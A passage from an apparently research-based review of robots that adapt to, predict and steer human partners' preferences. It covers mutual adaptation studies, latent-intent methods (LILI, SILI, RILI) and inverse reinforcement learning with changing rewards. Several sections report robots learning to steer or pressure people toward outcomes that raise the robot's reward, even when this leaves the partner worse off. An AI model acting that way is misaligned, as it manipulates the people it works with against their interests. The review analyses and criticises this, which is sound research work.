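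Twenty-two people tried this method in a driving simulation and compared it with two others. In one, the car asked questions when it was uncertain, and in the other it asked at random. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by 8% with the new method, 15% with the uncertainty method and 11% with random questions. The car also asked slightly fewer questions with the new method. People rated the new method higher on whether the car "drove in the way I wanted", but its advantage over the uncertainty method was not statistically significant.

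This method, too, treats every answer as evidence about one fixed preference, and the researchers told participants to express consistent preferences. Further questions become less useful as the car's estimate becomes more certain. If someone says several times that they would rather wait, the car may stop asking just as they lose patience. If the model allowed for switches between modes, its uncertainty would rise again after a long delay, which could make another question worthwhile. The method also assumes that people answer instantly, which is unrealistic in city traffic.

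People may still prefer the car to ask them rather than adapt silently. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) surveyed 126 people, who generally wanted in-car agents to have little autonomy, including over changes of driving mode. They were more willing to let an agent give weather updates or adjust the lighting on its own. This fits the complaints in Schwager and colleagues' study about unexplained changes.

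### Profiles that go out of date

The longer a car stores what it has learned about someone, the more likely some of it is to be wrong. Feng (2026) points out in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that habits change and that software updates can change what the car does well. A driver may have braked before a certain bend because the car used to take it badly, and the car may have stored that correction. If an update fixes the problem, the stored correction will make the car too slow there.

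Feng argues that a car should keep a record of serious failures and of the driver's corrections, but revise outdated expectations. It also needs to separate lasting preferences from the driver's present condition, because someone who likes assertive driving may not be alert enough to take the wheel now. The record should show when the profile, the stored memories and the software changed, so that researchers can trace a later problem to its cause. Several mathematical methods gradually reduce the weight of old data, but they solve only part of the problem, because an old correction may still be right and a recent one may have been an accident.

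To find out whether adaptation helps, Feng proposes following drivers over repeated use and comparing systems with persistent memory, recent history only, and no memory. The trial should include changes in what the car can do, corrections to stored preferences, and recovery after failures. Researchers would measure whether adaptation improves the car's current decisions and whether drivers notice when the car's limits have changed. Fewer interventions would not be enough to show that adaptation helps, since people may also stop correcting a car because they have given up.

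Schwager and colleagues compared learning with no learning over a few drives, but did not test a version that used only recent history. If that version did better than persistent memory after a preference changed, old data would be hurting performance. If persistent memory did better, old preferences would still be useful, perhaps because they come back. Showing that it helps to model the changes themselves would require a fourth version, with separate calm and hurried profiles and a learned rule for switching between them.

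## People who give up their first choice to suit a robot

A car that learns from its driver's corrections tries to match what the driver wants. But a robot sometimes has a reason not to follow its partner's preference, because it has information about the task that the partner lacks. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) gives the example of a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor then has a clear view of the doorway. The person doesn't know this and starts turning the table the other way.

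If the robot always gives way, the pair will do the job worse than they could, but if it never does, the person may stop trusting it or stop using it. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore built a robot that estimates how willing its partner is to change, and insists or yields accordingly. They call this mutual adaptation. In their experiments, many people switched to the robot's way, but it is much less clear that they came to prefer it.

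### Estimating whether someone will yield

The model assumes that a person is always following one of a few plans, such as turning the table clockwise or anticlockwise. Nikolaidis and colleagues call these plans "modes", meaning ways of doing a task rather than states of a person like calm and hurried. The designer lists the plans in advance, whereas some later methods learn a summary of a partner's strategy from observation. The person watches the robot and works out which plan it is following. If it differs from their own, they switch to the robot's plan with probability α, called their adaptability. This ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches after a single disagreement.

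The model also assumes that people react only to the last few moves, which is why Nikolaidis and colleagues named it the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model. In a pilot with 30 people and a memory of one move, person and robot sometimes kept swapping plans, like two pedestrians who step aside in the same direction. When a person went back to their first plan, which the robot had just been following, the robot took the change as a sign that the person was adapting to it. This happened in 23% of cases. With a memory of three moves, the robot could recognise that the person was insisting. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (2025), a review of the field, still cites the model as a guide to mutual adaptation.

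The robot doesn't know α when it meets someone new. Suppose it considers five values equally likely. After a disagreement, it multiplies its belief in each value by α if the person switches, or by 1 − α if they don't, and rescales:

| Adaptability α | Belief at the start | After the person yields | After the person insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
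| 0.75 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| Average α | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average is also the robot's estimate of the chance that this person will yield at the next disagreement. If the person insists a second time, the estimate falls to 0.17.

The update is harder when the robot can't see the person's plan. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick towards one of two bottles. People push the joystick the wrong way by mistake, and a push straight ahead fits either bottle, so the robot has to estimate the person's current goal and their α together.

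Suppose people push towards the bottle they want 90% of the time and towards the other 10% of the time. Someone who wants the left bottle sees the arm move clearly to the right. They then push right with probability 0.9α + 0.1(1 − α), because they may have switched to the right bottle or may still want the left one and have slipped. After a push to the right, the average α rises to 0.70 instead of 0.75, and the robot puts the probability that they now want the right bottle at 90%. After a push to the left, the average falls to 0.30 instead of 0.25. When the arm moves straight ahead, the person can't tell which bottle it is heading for. If they think both are equally likely, their chance of switching is only α/2.

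### When insisting is worth it

The robot plans several moves ahead, taking into account how each of the person's possible responses would change its beliefs, so it can insist partly to find out whether the person will yield. This kind of problem is called a mixed-observability Markov decision process because the robot can see some relevant facts, such as the table's position, but not others, such as α.

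The trade-off is easiest to see with the table, which does not move while the two partners push in opposite directions. In simulations for a later study, *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), the better way of carrying it had a reward of 20 and the other way 15, and each step of delay reduced rewards by 10%. After a disagreement, the robot can give way immediately, for a reward of 15, or insist. If it insists and the person follows, the reward is 20. If the person doesn't follow, they lose a step, and giving way afterwards is worth 13.5.

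With a 50% chance that the person follows, insisting is worth 16.75 on average. After one refusal the chance is 25%, and insisting is worth 15.1, still slightly more than giving way. After a second refusal it is worth only 14.6, so the robot should give way. (This leaves out the possibility that both partners change direction at once.)

The joystick is different because only the robot moves the arm. The robot could ignore the person and go to the bottle it considers better. Nikolaidis and colleagues prevented this by adding a penalty for disagreement. The better bottle was worth 11 points and the other 10, and the robot lost 0.32 points for each step on which the arm was clearly heading for a bottle the person didn't want. The robot therefore scores higher by insisting if this causes no more than three such steps.

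The robot's behavior depends heavily on the size of the penalty, which stands in for lost trust. Nikolaidis (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied the penalty in simulation. The robot always ignored the person when the penalty was below 0.32, and almost always followed them when it was 0.45 or more. The experiment used a value right at the edge of the narrow range between the two. Nikolaidis suggests modelling trust directly instead, but until someone does, the designer decides how much disagreement a person should have to put up with.

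### Two bottles and a joystick

Fifty-one people took part in the experiment with the arm. Each said which bottle they wanted to pick up first, and the researchers then programmed the robot to treat the other bottle as better. Each person did the task three times with one of three robots.

In the mutual-adaptation group, 9 of 16 people guided the arm to the robot's bottle on the last trial, and 12 of 16 did so at least once. Only one of those who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot. In a second group, where the robot helped people reach the bottle they seemed to want, 2 of 17 changed goal. So the robot's resistance probably caused most of the switching. For the remaining 18 people, the arm always went to the robot's bottle.

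Nikolaidis and colleagues scored performance by which bottle the arm reached. The robot that never switched to the person's choice got the maximum score by design. The mutually adapting robot scored significantly lower than that robot and significantly higher than the one that followed the person. The researchers decided which bottle was better after hearing each person's choice, so the score measures how often the robot's choice prevailed over the person's.

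People rated their trust in the mutually adaptive robot at 3.94 out of 5 on average, significantly higher than trust in the robot that never gave way. They also rated their collaboration with it more highly. Neither rating differed significantly from those for the robot that followed, although with groups of 16 and 17 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers told people working with the adaptive and following robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, but they don't mention warning those working with the robot that never gave way. If that group wasn't warned, surprise may account for some of its lower trust.

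### The table and the hallway

The earlier table-carrying experiment took place online. Sixty-nine people clicked buttons to turn the table, and a video showed it turning when the robot's move agreed with theirs. The researchers told participants that the table already pointed slightly towards the worse position, which made that position look closer. They excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's way.

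With the mutually adaptive robot, 57% of people ended up carrying the table the robot's way, compared with 26% with a robot that learned their preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). People also trusted the adaptive robot more than one that always insisted on its way (p = 0.048), but they were not significantly more satisfied with the teamwork. Everyone who worked with the insistent robot eventually turned the table its way because they could not finish otherwise, so nobody could tell from that behavior alone what they preferred.

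In a second experiment, 43 people did the task in two parts, and the robot forgot what it had learned about them in between. Everyone who had adapted in the first part adapted again in the second, but only 13% of those who had insisted changed. People were more likely to adapt in the first part if they began with more trust in the robot and less confidence in themselves. Nikolaidis and colleagues had expected that if the robot gave way to people who insisted, they would trust it more and be more flexible later. Their trust rose, but so did their confidence that they could complete the task, and most went on insisting.

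In a third experiment, 58 people did the table task and then a different one, in which they and the robot had to pass each other in a hallway. Of those who had insisted in the table task, 79% insisted again in the hallway. Only half of those who had adapted in the table task adapted again, so adapting in one task only weakly predicted adapting in the next.

The reasons people gave help explain this. One person who insisted in the hallway "knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground". Among people who adapted with the table but not in the hallway, 29% said that they were on the correct side, since people should walk on the right, and that the robot would eventually move. These people were predicting what the robot would do, much as a driver judges whether a merging car will force its way in. If the robot infers a low α from their refusal, its estimate partly reflects how likely they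 think it is to give way. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that people adapt less the more adaptable they believe the robot to be, but they left testing this to future work.

### Changed wants, new information or compliance

Somebody who switches to the robot's plan may now prefer it, may have learned that it works better, or may still prefer their own plan but go along with the robot to finish the job.

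The bottle experiment gave people almost nothing to learn, because the bottles stood symmetrically on the table and only the robot's program made one better. At most, a person could have guessed that the robot had a reason for insisting. Of the 12 people who went to the robot's bottle at least once, three had gone back to their own by the last trial, which doesn't suggest that they had come to prefer the robot's.

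With the table, the robot did have a reason, and some people worked it out, commenting that the robot wanted to face the door. Others thought that it "was probably unable to move backwards", or that someone had programmed it to move that way. In the hallway, one person who switched thought it would be "easier". A person who cares a little about which way the table turns, but more about finishing, will also switch without any change in their weights. Online workers were paid a fixed fee of 50 cents, so they had good reason to finish quickly.

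The study in which robots could speak gives the best evidence on whether people were persuaded. Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues had 151 people do the table-carrying task online with one of three robots. When the robot never spoke, 60% adapted. When it could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task", 79% adapted, but the difference was not significant. When it could give an instruction such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise", everyone adapted, although some did so before hearing it speak.

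Many people doubted the robot's claim to know the best way. One wrote that the robot "thinks that he knows better than me". If people had switched mainly because they believed the robot's way was better, the claim should have worked at least as well as the instruction. The researchers then tried a more confident version, "I know the best way of doing the task", with 52 more people. Ninety percent adapted, again not a significant improvement, and one person said that the robot "was wrong, which made me not trust it". Some people evidently did what the robot wanted without believing it. However, the claim gave no reason that people could check, and a robot that mentioned its sensor and the doorway might have persuaded more of them.

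*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) models a person who adapts by learning what the robot's actions do. The person and the robot repeatedly clear a table. When the robot reaches for the nearer bottle, it knocks a bin onto the floor, so next time the person moves the bin out of the way. The person has adapted without copying the robot's plan, and still doesn't know that the robot is too weak to lift the full bottle farther away. In the model, the person starts with mistaken ideas about what each combination of actions achieves. Each time the robot acts, the person may learn the true results of that action, and then responds as well as they can. A robot using this model sometimes fails on purpose early on, so that the person learns its limits while there is still time to benefit. In an experiment, teams performed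 better when the robot used this model than when it assumed that people adopt its whole plan.

The person wanted a clear table all along and has only found out what the robot can do, though Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues describe the switch as a change in the person's reward function. Similarly, the driver who overtakes because the bend has straightened out and the road is visibly empty still wants the same thing as before.

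Pressure to agree with robots can also change people's answers when there is no joint task to finish. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018), people changed their answers to match a group of robots 29% of the time, compared with 6% in a control group. Many stopped doing so after the robots chose a wrong answer, so trust was part of the reason. In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots* (Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues), 63 people played a subjective game with three robots. The paper concluded that people conform both because they believe the robots and because they feel pressure.

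Compliance seems the best explanation for most of the switching with the bottles and the table, though some people also seem to have guessed that the robot had a good reason. An extra trial could test this. After someone has switched, the robot could stop resisting and follow whatever they do. People who had only complied should return to their first choice, while those who had changed their minds should stay with the new one. To separate learning from a change in values, the researchers could then explain that the robot's way has no advantage.

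### Stubbornness that grows along the way

The robot that does not speak treats α as constant throughout a task, so a person is as likely to yield at the tenth disagreement as at the first. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, instead let resistance build up. In their model, a person and a robot carry an object past obstacles, and several routes lead to the destination. The person's stubbornness after k steps is

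φ(k) = φ(0) × exp(g(k)/η)

Here φ(0) is the person's initial stubbornness, and g(k) is their accumulated discomfort. At each step, g grows by the probability that the person would rather be heading somewhere else. A larger η represents a more tolerant person. The robot leads while φ is at most 1, giving more weight to its estimate of the person's view of the routes as φ rises. Once φ passes 1, the robot follows for the rest of the trip.

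Suppose φ starts at 0.5 and the robot is certain that it is going against the person's wishes. It hands over the lead after four steps if the person is less tolerant (η = 5) and after eleven if they are more tolerant (η = 15). If the robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is going against their wishes, the less tolerant person takes over after seven steps. Discomfort never falls, even if the robot changes to the route the person wants. Like Gong and colleagues' patience threshold for drivers, the handover rule is fixed and applies to a running total.

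Mahmud and colleagues set the model's parameters using responses from twenty people, none of whom carried anything. For each of four maps, participants first rated how likely they would be to take each of four routes. The researchers used three maps to fit the model and the fourth to check it. On that map, participants gave the most popular route a 41% likelihood on average, and the model predicted 46%. The same people then watched videos of a robot leading the way and said when they would stop following it. The researchers calculated each person's η from these times. They assumed the exponential form, based on the idea that people lose patience faster as discomfort grows.

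The evidence that the method improves teamwork comes entirely from simulation. On the fourth map, the average cost, which combines distance and collision risk, was 2,280 when the robot followed the simulated person's preferred route throughout. Letting the robot lead at first reduced this to 2,214 for simulated people with η = 5 and to 1,767 for more tolerant ones. Mahmud and colleagues also tested only in simulation how the robot should position its arm while it waits to see which route the person will take. They acknowledge that images and videos don't capture the physical interaction, and plan to study people carrying real objects.

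A robot could easily mistake agreement for a change of preference, as one simulated trip shows. The person favoured one route and the robot another. The more tolerant people's stubbornness passed 1 at step 42 or 66. By then, the team had moved so far that the robot's route was better by the person's own standards. The person still weighed risk and distance as before, and only their position had changed, though Mahmud and colleagues describe this as the person changing their preference. Even if it were acceptable to win someone's agreement this way, a robot that took it as a sign of flexibility would expect too little resistance at the start of the next trip.

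## Robots that predict and steer a partner's next strategy

The robots that carried tables and reached for bottles worked from a designer's list of plans. Since 2020, some researchers have built robots that use neither such a list nor a model of what the person values. These robots learn a latent strategy, which is a compact representation of how a partner will behave in the next encounter, and they learn how their own actions change it. A robot that can predict such a change can also cause it, and some of these robots steered their partners without being rewarded for doing so.

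Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, give the example of an autonomous car that brakes to slow the traffic behind it before a construction zone. The first time, the driver behind brakes too. If that driver saw no reason to slow down, they may go around the car next time. A car that had learned that braking slows this driver would then predict the wrong response. The driver's preferences need not have changed, since the driver may just have learned that this car brakes for no reason. Their method, Learning and Influencing Latent Intent (LILI), doesn't try to determine whether the driver's preferences changed or only their expectations of the car.

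### Learning the code

LILI divides time into separate interactions, such as one meeting a day on the same road. The partner keeps one strategy, z, throughout an interaction and may change it before the next:

zᵢ₊₁ ~ f(zᵢ, τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the robot's record of interaction i, f is the partner's rule for changing strategy, and ~ means the change may be partly random. The record contains only the robot's own states, actions and rewards, and the robot never observes z or f.

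Two neural networks learn the code together. The encoder takes the record of one interaction and predicts the partner's strategy in the next interaction as eight numbers. The decoder takes those numbers and the robot's state and action at some moment in that interaction, and predicts the state and reward that follow.

In one of the driving simulations, a robot car tries to pass another driver, who always moves into the lane where the robot passed last time. If the robot last passed on the left, the other driver moves left, and passing on the left again causes a collision. The decoder can predict that collision only if the code indicates that the driver will move left. Training adjusts both networks to make the decoder's predictions more accurate, so the encoder learns, without any strategy labels, to turn a record of passing on the left into a code for a driver who will block the left.

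A third network, the policy, chooses the robot's actions based on its current state and the predicted code. It learns by trial and error.

### Steering as a by-product

The policy's training maximises reward over the whole series of interactions:

Σ γⁱ × (expected total reward in interaction i)

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later interactions count for less. The robot will learn to change its partner's strategy if its current behaviour affects the partner's next strategy and some strategies bring the robot more reward than others, even though no term in this sum rewards the change itself.

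Xie and colleagues' air hockey experiment had both features. One robot arm shot the puck left, middle or right, and another tried to block it. The shooter never aimed at the same place twice in a row, and it aimed away from where the blocker had ended up. After a shot down the middle, for instance, it aimed left next if the puck had arrived left of the blocker's centre, and right if the puck had arrived right of it. The blocker earned 1 point for a block, or 2 if the shot was on the left.

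Suppose a shot is coming down the middle, and the blocker will stop both this one and the next. It earns 1 point now whichever side of its paddle it uses. With a discount of 0.9, the two interactions together are worth:

Left side of the paddle (next shot goes left): 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

Right side of the paddle (next shot goes right): 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

A robot trained only on the current interaction has no reason to prefer either side, but one trained on the whole series will use the left side, which makes the shooter aim left.

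LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots. A standard learning method without the code blocked 44%, mostly by guarding one half of the table, and random movement blocked 18%. Against LILI, the shooter aimed left 41% of the time; the maximum was 50%, because the shooter could not aim left twice in a row. Against a version of LILI trained only for the current interaction, the shooter spread shots evenly. Steering raised the average reward from 1.0 to 1.15 per shot.

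In the driving simulations, prediction alone was enough, and steering the other driver's strategy added nothing because every lane was equally good for the robot. A car that could not predict the other driver's lane could pass safely at most about half the time, by choosing lanes at random. LILI eventually passed safely every time, even in a more realistic simulator where it had to control the steering wheel.

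The steering version did not work against people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, and their less precise shots got past. It probably learned this habit from steering, since the side of the paddle that the puck hit decided where the next shot went. Xie and colleagues therefore tested the version that only predicts, against one expert player who aimed away from the previous block. The robot stopped 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the method without the code.

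LILI also performed worse with partners who have long memories. In a simulated chase, the target moved according to where the robot had finished most of its last N interactions, and the encoder received all N records. The robot's average reward fell from −0.72 when N was 1 to −1.74 when N was 5 and −4.49 when N was 11, compared with −5.16 for a robot without the code. Xie and colleagues expect people to react mostly to recent events, but the method would have difficulty with a driver whose patience wears down over many encounters.

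### Rewarding a partner for staying the same

It takes a lot of data to learn how a partner's strategy changes. Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, suggest that the robot should instead get its partner to stop changing. Their method, Stable Influencing of Latent Intent (SILI), adds a second term to the robot's reward:

R = (1 − β) × task reward + β × stability reward

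The stability reward falls as the distance between the partner's last two predicted codes grows. In most experiments the codes were categories, so the reward was 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed. The weight β was usually 0.5. In one simulated chase, the robot never learned to stabilise its partner when β was too low, and neglected the chase when β was too high.

The driving simulation had three lanes and a hazard in the middle one. If the robot car moved left early enough for the other driver to react, that driver moved right in the next interaction. Otherwise, the other driver cut into whichever lane the robot had last used. SILI learned to pass early on the left every time, which kept the other driver on the right. It was the only method tested that avoided all collisions.

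A convention like this is good for both drivers, but the stability reward also penalises changes that do no harm. With β at 0.5, a change in the other driver's strategy reduces the robot's reward at a time step by as much as a collision does. Suppose Ana, the invented driver with two modes, keeps right on calm days and moves left when she is in a hurry. The robot loses reward on her hurried days even if she never gets in its way, so it will learn to keep her on the right if it can. Wang and colleagues tested SILI only in simulation, and they leave open how a robot should stabilise a person's behaviour.

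### Partners who change by different rules

LILI and SILI both assume that every partner follows the same rule f, but people follow different rules. After seeing a robot pick a green block, one person may pick green to help it, another may avoid green, and a third may ignore the robot.

In *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent), Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) have the encoder read the last four interactions instead of one, which may help it recognise the rule the current partner is following. When the robot meets someone with an unfamiliar rule, it keeps its policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then chooses the movement with the highest predicted reward from those it has already learned. A robot that can already push blocks across a table doesn't have to relearn this for each new person.

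They tested this with 18 people, who each built 35 towers. A robot arm pushed four coloured blocks to different distances, and the person stacked them. The robot's reward was higher the closer the result came to a target tower, which nobody had described to the participants. For variety, the researchers told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot's training had not included the last rule. RILI's reward settled higher than SILI's for all three rules, and the difference over the last five towers was significant (p < 0.001). SILI often left the blocks at similar distances, so people stacked them roughly at random.

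The two robots and three rules made six combinations, with only about three people in each. Still, the result shows that a robot can get people to build a tower they have never heard of by arranging what is within reach. It provides little evidence about preferences, because the participants were following instructions and had no reason to care which tower they built.

*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) describes a later version that separates the partner's strategy from the rule by which it changes. One encoder extracts a strategy from each interaction, and another summarises the rule behind the recent series of strategies. A predictor combines the latest strategy with the rule to estimate the next one, and the policy receives both this estimate and a measure of its uncertainty.

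In the first test of this version, 22 people played tag on a screen. In each round they chose a hiding place on a circle, up to a quarter of the way round from their last one, and the robot tried to reach them without seeing where they were. The robot learned from scratch and kept learning from one player to the next, for 15,000 rounds with each method. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. The robot began every round in the upper half of the circle, so people who hid there were easier to reach. Over the last 1,000 rounds, players hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI.

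The second test was another tower task, in which 11 people played 30 rounds with each method. The person picked one of five coloured blocks, and the robot tried to pick the same colour. The robot had first practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated partners. RILI matched more blocks than LILI for 10 of the 11 people. LILI reached for the middle block 87% of the time, although people chose it only 34% of the time. The middle is a safe guess because the reward depended on the distance to the correct block.

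This second study tests prediction more than steering, since the researchers asked people to keep to one pattern throughout. Two participants chose to copy the robot's last pick as their pattern. With LILI, which was stuck on the middle block, both ended up picking that block too, so LILI did in effect steer them.

### What the code leaves out

These researchers deliberately avoid estimating the partner's reward function. Estimating it usually requires predefined features and an assumption that people choose roughly what is best for them according to those features. Parekh and Losey want a robot that needs neither. Xie and colleagues add that people coordinate every day without modelling each other in detail. This position is reasonable, because in Tian and colleagues' study of merging, drivers appeared to value different things depending on how the model assumed they reasoned. A robot avoids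 that problem if it predicts behaviour directly.

The drawback is that the code only has to contain what helps predict the robot's own experience. Suppose two drivers keep right whenever a SILI car comes past. One likes the right lane, while the other would rather be on the left but has given up because the car always gets there first. If the car's states and rewards are the same with both drivers, its training does not push it to assign them different codes, however often it encounters them. The car also receives the full stability reward with both drivers.

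In the game of tag, participants had a known and constant preference, which was to avoid capture. RILI still changed their strategy in the robot's favour, getting them to hide where it could reach them more easily. Losing a game did them no harm, but a robot trained this way for traffic or factory work could earn more and more reward while its partner did steadily worse.

The designer could add the partner's benefit to the robot's reward, but somebody would then have to estimate that benefit, which these methods were meant to avoid. An easier check, as with the bottles and the table, would be to have the robot stop steering for a while and see whether its partner went back to their old behaviour. But a partner who kept the new behaviour might just have got used to the new arrangement.

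A robot using one of these methods is unlikely to run such a check on its own. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that methods like LILI in effect treat the robot's best guess about its partner as certain, so the robot assigns no value to acting just to learn more.

### Steering that wears off

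Sagheb and colleagues also found that a robot's influence on people does not last long. They rewarded a simulated autonomous car for slowing down a human driver on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car treated each meeting as a new game against someone who always responds the same way, and did not use a latent strategy. Forty-five people met the car online and ten met it in a driving simulator, 36 times each. By the end, the online participants passed the car more often than at the start, and the simulator drivers got further along the road.

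Participants earned points for progress and lost them for collisions. Their behaviour changed a great deal even though this scoring stayed the same. The simulator drivers had also practised until they reached expert scores, so they were not just getting better at driving. People most likely changed their behaviour because they learned what the car would do.

Sagheb and colleagues' method also models how the robot's own behaviour changes the partner's rule. A driver who slows down when the robot car cuts in may, after enough repetitions, start accelerating to keep it out. RILI can detect that a rule has changed, but it doesn't model how its own behaviour contributed to the change. In simulations, the new method steered partners more often than RILI did.

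The user study compared the new method only with game-theoretic methods. Twenty participants encountered each of three simulated cars 60 times, one using the new method and two using game-theoretic methods. The car using the new method kept slowing people down on the highway and crossing ahead of them at the intersection, while they learned to get around the other two. Participants also rated it as harder to predict and felt they had changed their driving more because of it. In a related study with 11 people, a drone varied how close someone had to come before it gave way. It spent less time backing off than a drone with a fixed distance.

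Sagheb and colleagues count a change in someone's behaviour as influence only if it raises the robot's reward. In the driving study, the robot's reward rose when the human driver went more slowly, which lowered the driver's score. The drivers had fewer collisions at the intersection, so they may not have been worse off overall, but the robot's steering would have counted as a success even if they were.

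Unpredictability has a cost of its own. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, argue that it makes people trust the robot less and narrows safety margins. Their controller scores the effect of each possible plan on the other driver using:

β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The influence cost rises when the other driver comes to see the car as easy to exploit, and the trust cost rises when the car drives erratically. In repeated lane merges, the controller did about as well as methods that rely on unpredictability, and participants trusted it significantly more. Mun and colleagues also ran the controller on real vehicles.

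BAIT brings back a simple model of what the partner wants. It describes the other driver's strategy as a set of weights on concerns such as progress and safety, much like the weights w in an ordinary reward function. A second variable, which changes more slowly, represents how defensive the driver believes the robot to be. A driver who expects the robot to give way puts more weight on progress and refuses to let it in, while one who expects it to push in puts more weight on safety and yields. In this model, the robot changes the driver's weights by changing what the driver believes about it. A model with fixed weights could predict the same merge if the driver only revised their estimate of the risk, like the egoist in the merging example, who drops back because the other car may force its way in.

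Mun and colleagues' model can represent a driver who yields out of concern for safety, which LILI's latent code might not. But its trust term rewards the car for being predictable, even if the other person resents what it predictably does, such as pushing in front of them every morning.

A robot can also steer people in order to find out what they want. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot guides its partner towards moments when different goals call for different actions. Pancakes and muffins both begin with mixing batter, so the robot learns little by watching someone mix. Suppose at the next step, people making pancakes reach for a frying pan 90% of the time and people making muffins do so 10% of the time. If the robot initially considers both goals equally likely, seeing its partner reach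 for the pan raises its belief in pancakes to 90%. The robot therefore has a reason to help its partner reach that step sooner.

In a shared cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, this method identified people's goals earlier and more accurately than the methods Ghose and colleagues compared it with. However, it requires a list of possible goals and assumes that people keep the same goal throughout, so it doesn't account for a cook who switches to muffins after heating the pan.

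## Recovering changing rewards from records of behaviour

A robot can sometimes gather evidence by asking questions or steering people into situations that reveal their preferences, but often only a record of past behaviour is available, such as a year of someone's commutes or the treatments that doctors gave in a hospital. Inverse reinforcement learning can fit a reward function to such a record, but it relies heavily on the reward staying the same. If the reward may differ at every step, some sequence of rewards can explain almost any behaviour, so researchers have to assume something about how the reward changes.

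### Why almost any record fits

People who plan ahead care about where an action leads as well as what it brings now. The maximum-entropy model expresses this with a long-run score for each action:

Qₜ(s, a) = rₜ(s, a) + γ × E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

Here rₜ is the reward at time t for action a in state s, s′ is the state that follows, E is the average over possible next states, and γ is a discount on the future. Vₜ(s) is the value of being in state s at time t, and it equals the logarithm of the sum of exp(Qₜ(s, a)) over all available actions. The person chooses by the softmax rule, applied to Q instead of the immediate reward. The logarithm of the probability of an action, log πₜ(a | s), is therefore Qₜ(s, a) − Vₜ(s). Substituting for Q and rearranging gives:

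rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a | s) + Vₜ(s) − γ × E[Vₜ₊₁(s′)]

The record provides only the probabilities π. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) starts from a proof by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) that V can be any function that is zero after the last step. For any such V, the formula produces a reward that makes the observed behaviour optimal.

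Suppose a record covers a driver's choices over two steps behind a tractor. At each step the driver can wait, which leaves them behind it, or overtake, which puts them on a clear road. They overtake with probability 27% at the first step and, if they are still behind, 73% at the second. With no discounting and every V set to zero, overtaking is worth 1 less than waiting at the first step and 1 more at the second, so under this assumption the driver has lost patience. If we instead set the value of being behind the tractor to 3 at the first step and 2 at the second, and leave the other values at zero, the formula gives rewards of 0.69 for waiting and 1.69 for overtaking at both steps. These rewards fit the record exactly too, but they describe an unusual driver, who always enjoys overtaking and tends to wait at first because overtaking immediately would use up the only chance to do it.

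A longer record doesn't remove the ambiguity. With 25 states, five actions and 50 steps, there are 6,250 equations, one for each action probability. The unknowns are 6,250 rewards and 1,250 values of V, so 1,250 of them can be chosen freely. If the reward has to be the same at every step, there are only 125 unknown rewards, and most patterns of behaviour don't fit any choice of them.

Some records of behaviour can rule out a fixed reward. Economists test for this with Afriat's theorem. Suppose a shopper buys basket A on Monday although B would have cost less, and buys B on Tuesday although A would have cost less. If more is always better, no fixed utility function explains both purchases. But the shopper may have made a mistake, so failing the test doesn't prove that preferences changed. If the purchases pass, the test identifies only a set of possible utility functions. *Inverse Reinforcement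 Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to radars that adapt to what they are tracking.

### The fewest switches

Shehab and colleagues choose the explanation in which the reward changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the end of the record and looks for the longest final stretch that one reward could explain. It tests a stretch by checking whether a set of linear equations has a solution. It finds where the longest stretch begins by bisection, trying a point halfway back and then moving earlier if a solution exists or later if it doesn't. It then marks a switch at the start of the stretch and repeats the search on the rest of the record.

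Shehab and colleagues prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches, in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If one reward explains a stretch, it also explains any shorter stretch inside it, so no other explanation can reach further back with the same number of switches. The proof also needs the reward chosen for a later stretch not to limit how far an earlier one can reach. (The printed argument for this adjusts the reward only at the last step of a stretch, which would stop it being constant. Subtracting the same function of the state from V throughout the stretch, including its end point, keeps the reward constant and repairs the argument.)

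The algorithm would report no switch for the driver behind the tractor, even if the driver had lost patience. When several switching times are possible, it also picks the earliest ones.

The researchers tested it on a simulated grid of 25 squares, with five switches at random times over 50 steps and ten different sets of rewards. With the exact action probabilities, it found every switch. With probabilities estimated from recorded runs, it needed an enormous amount of data:

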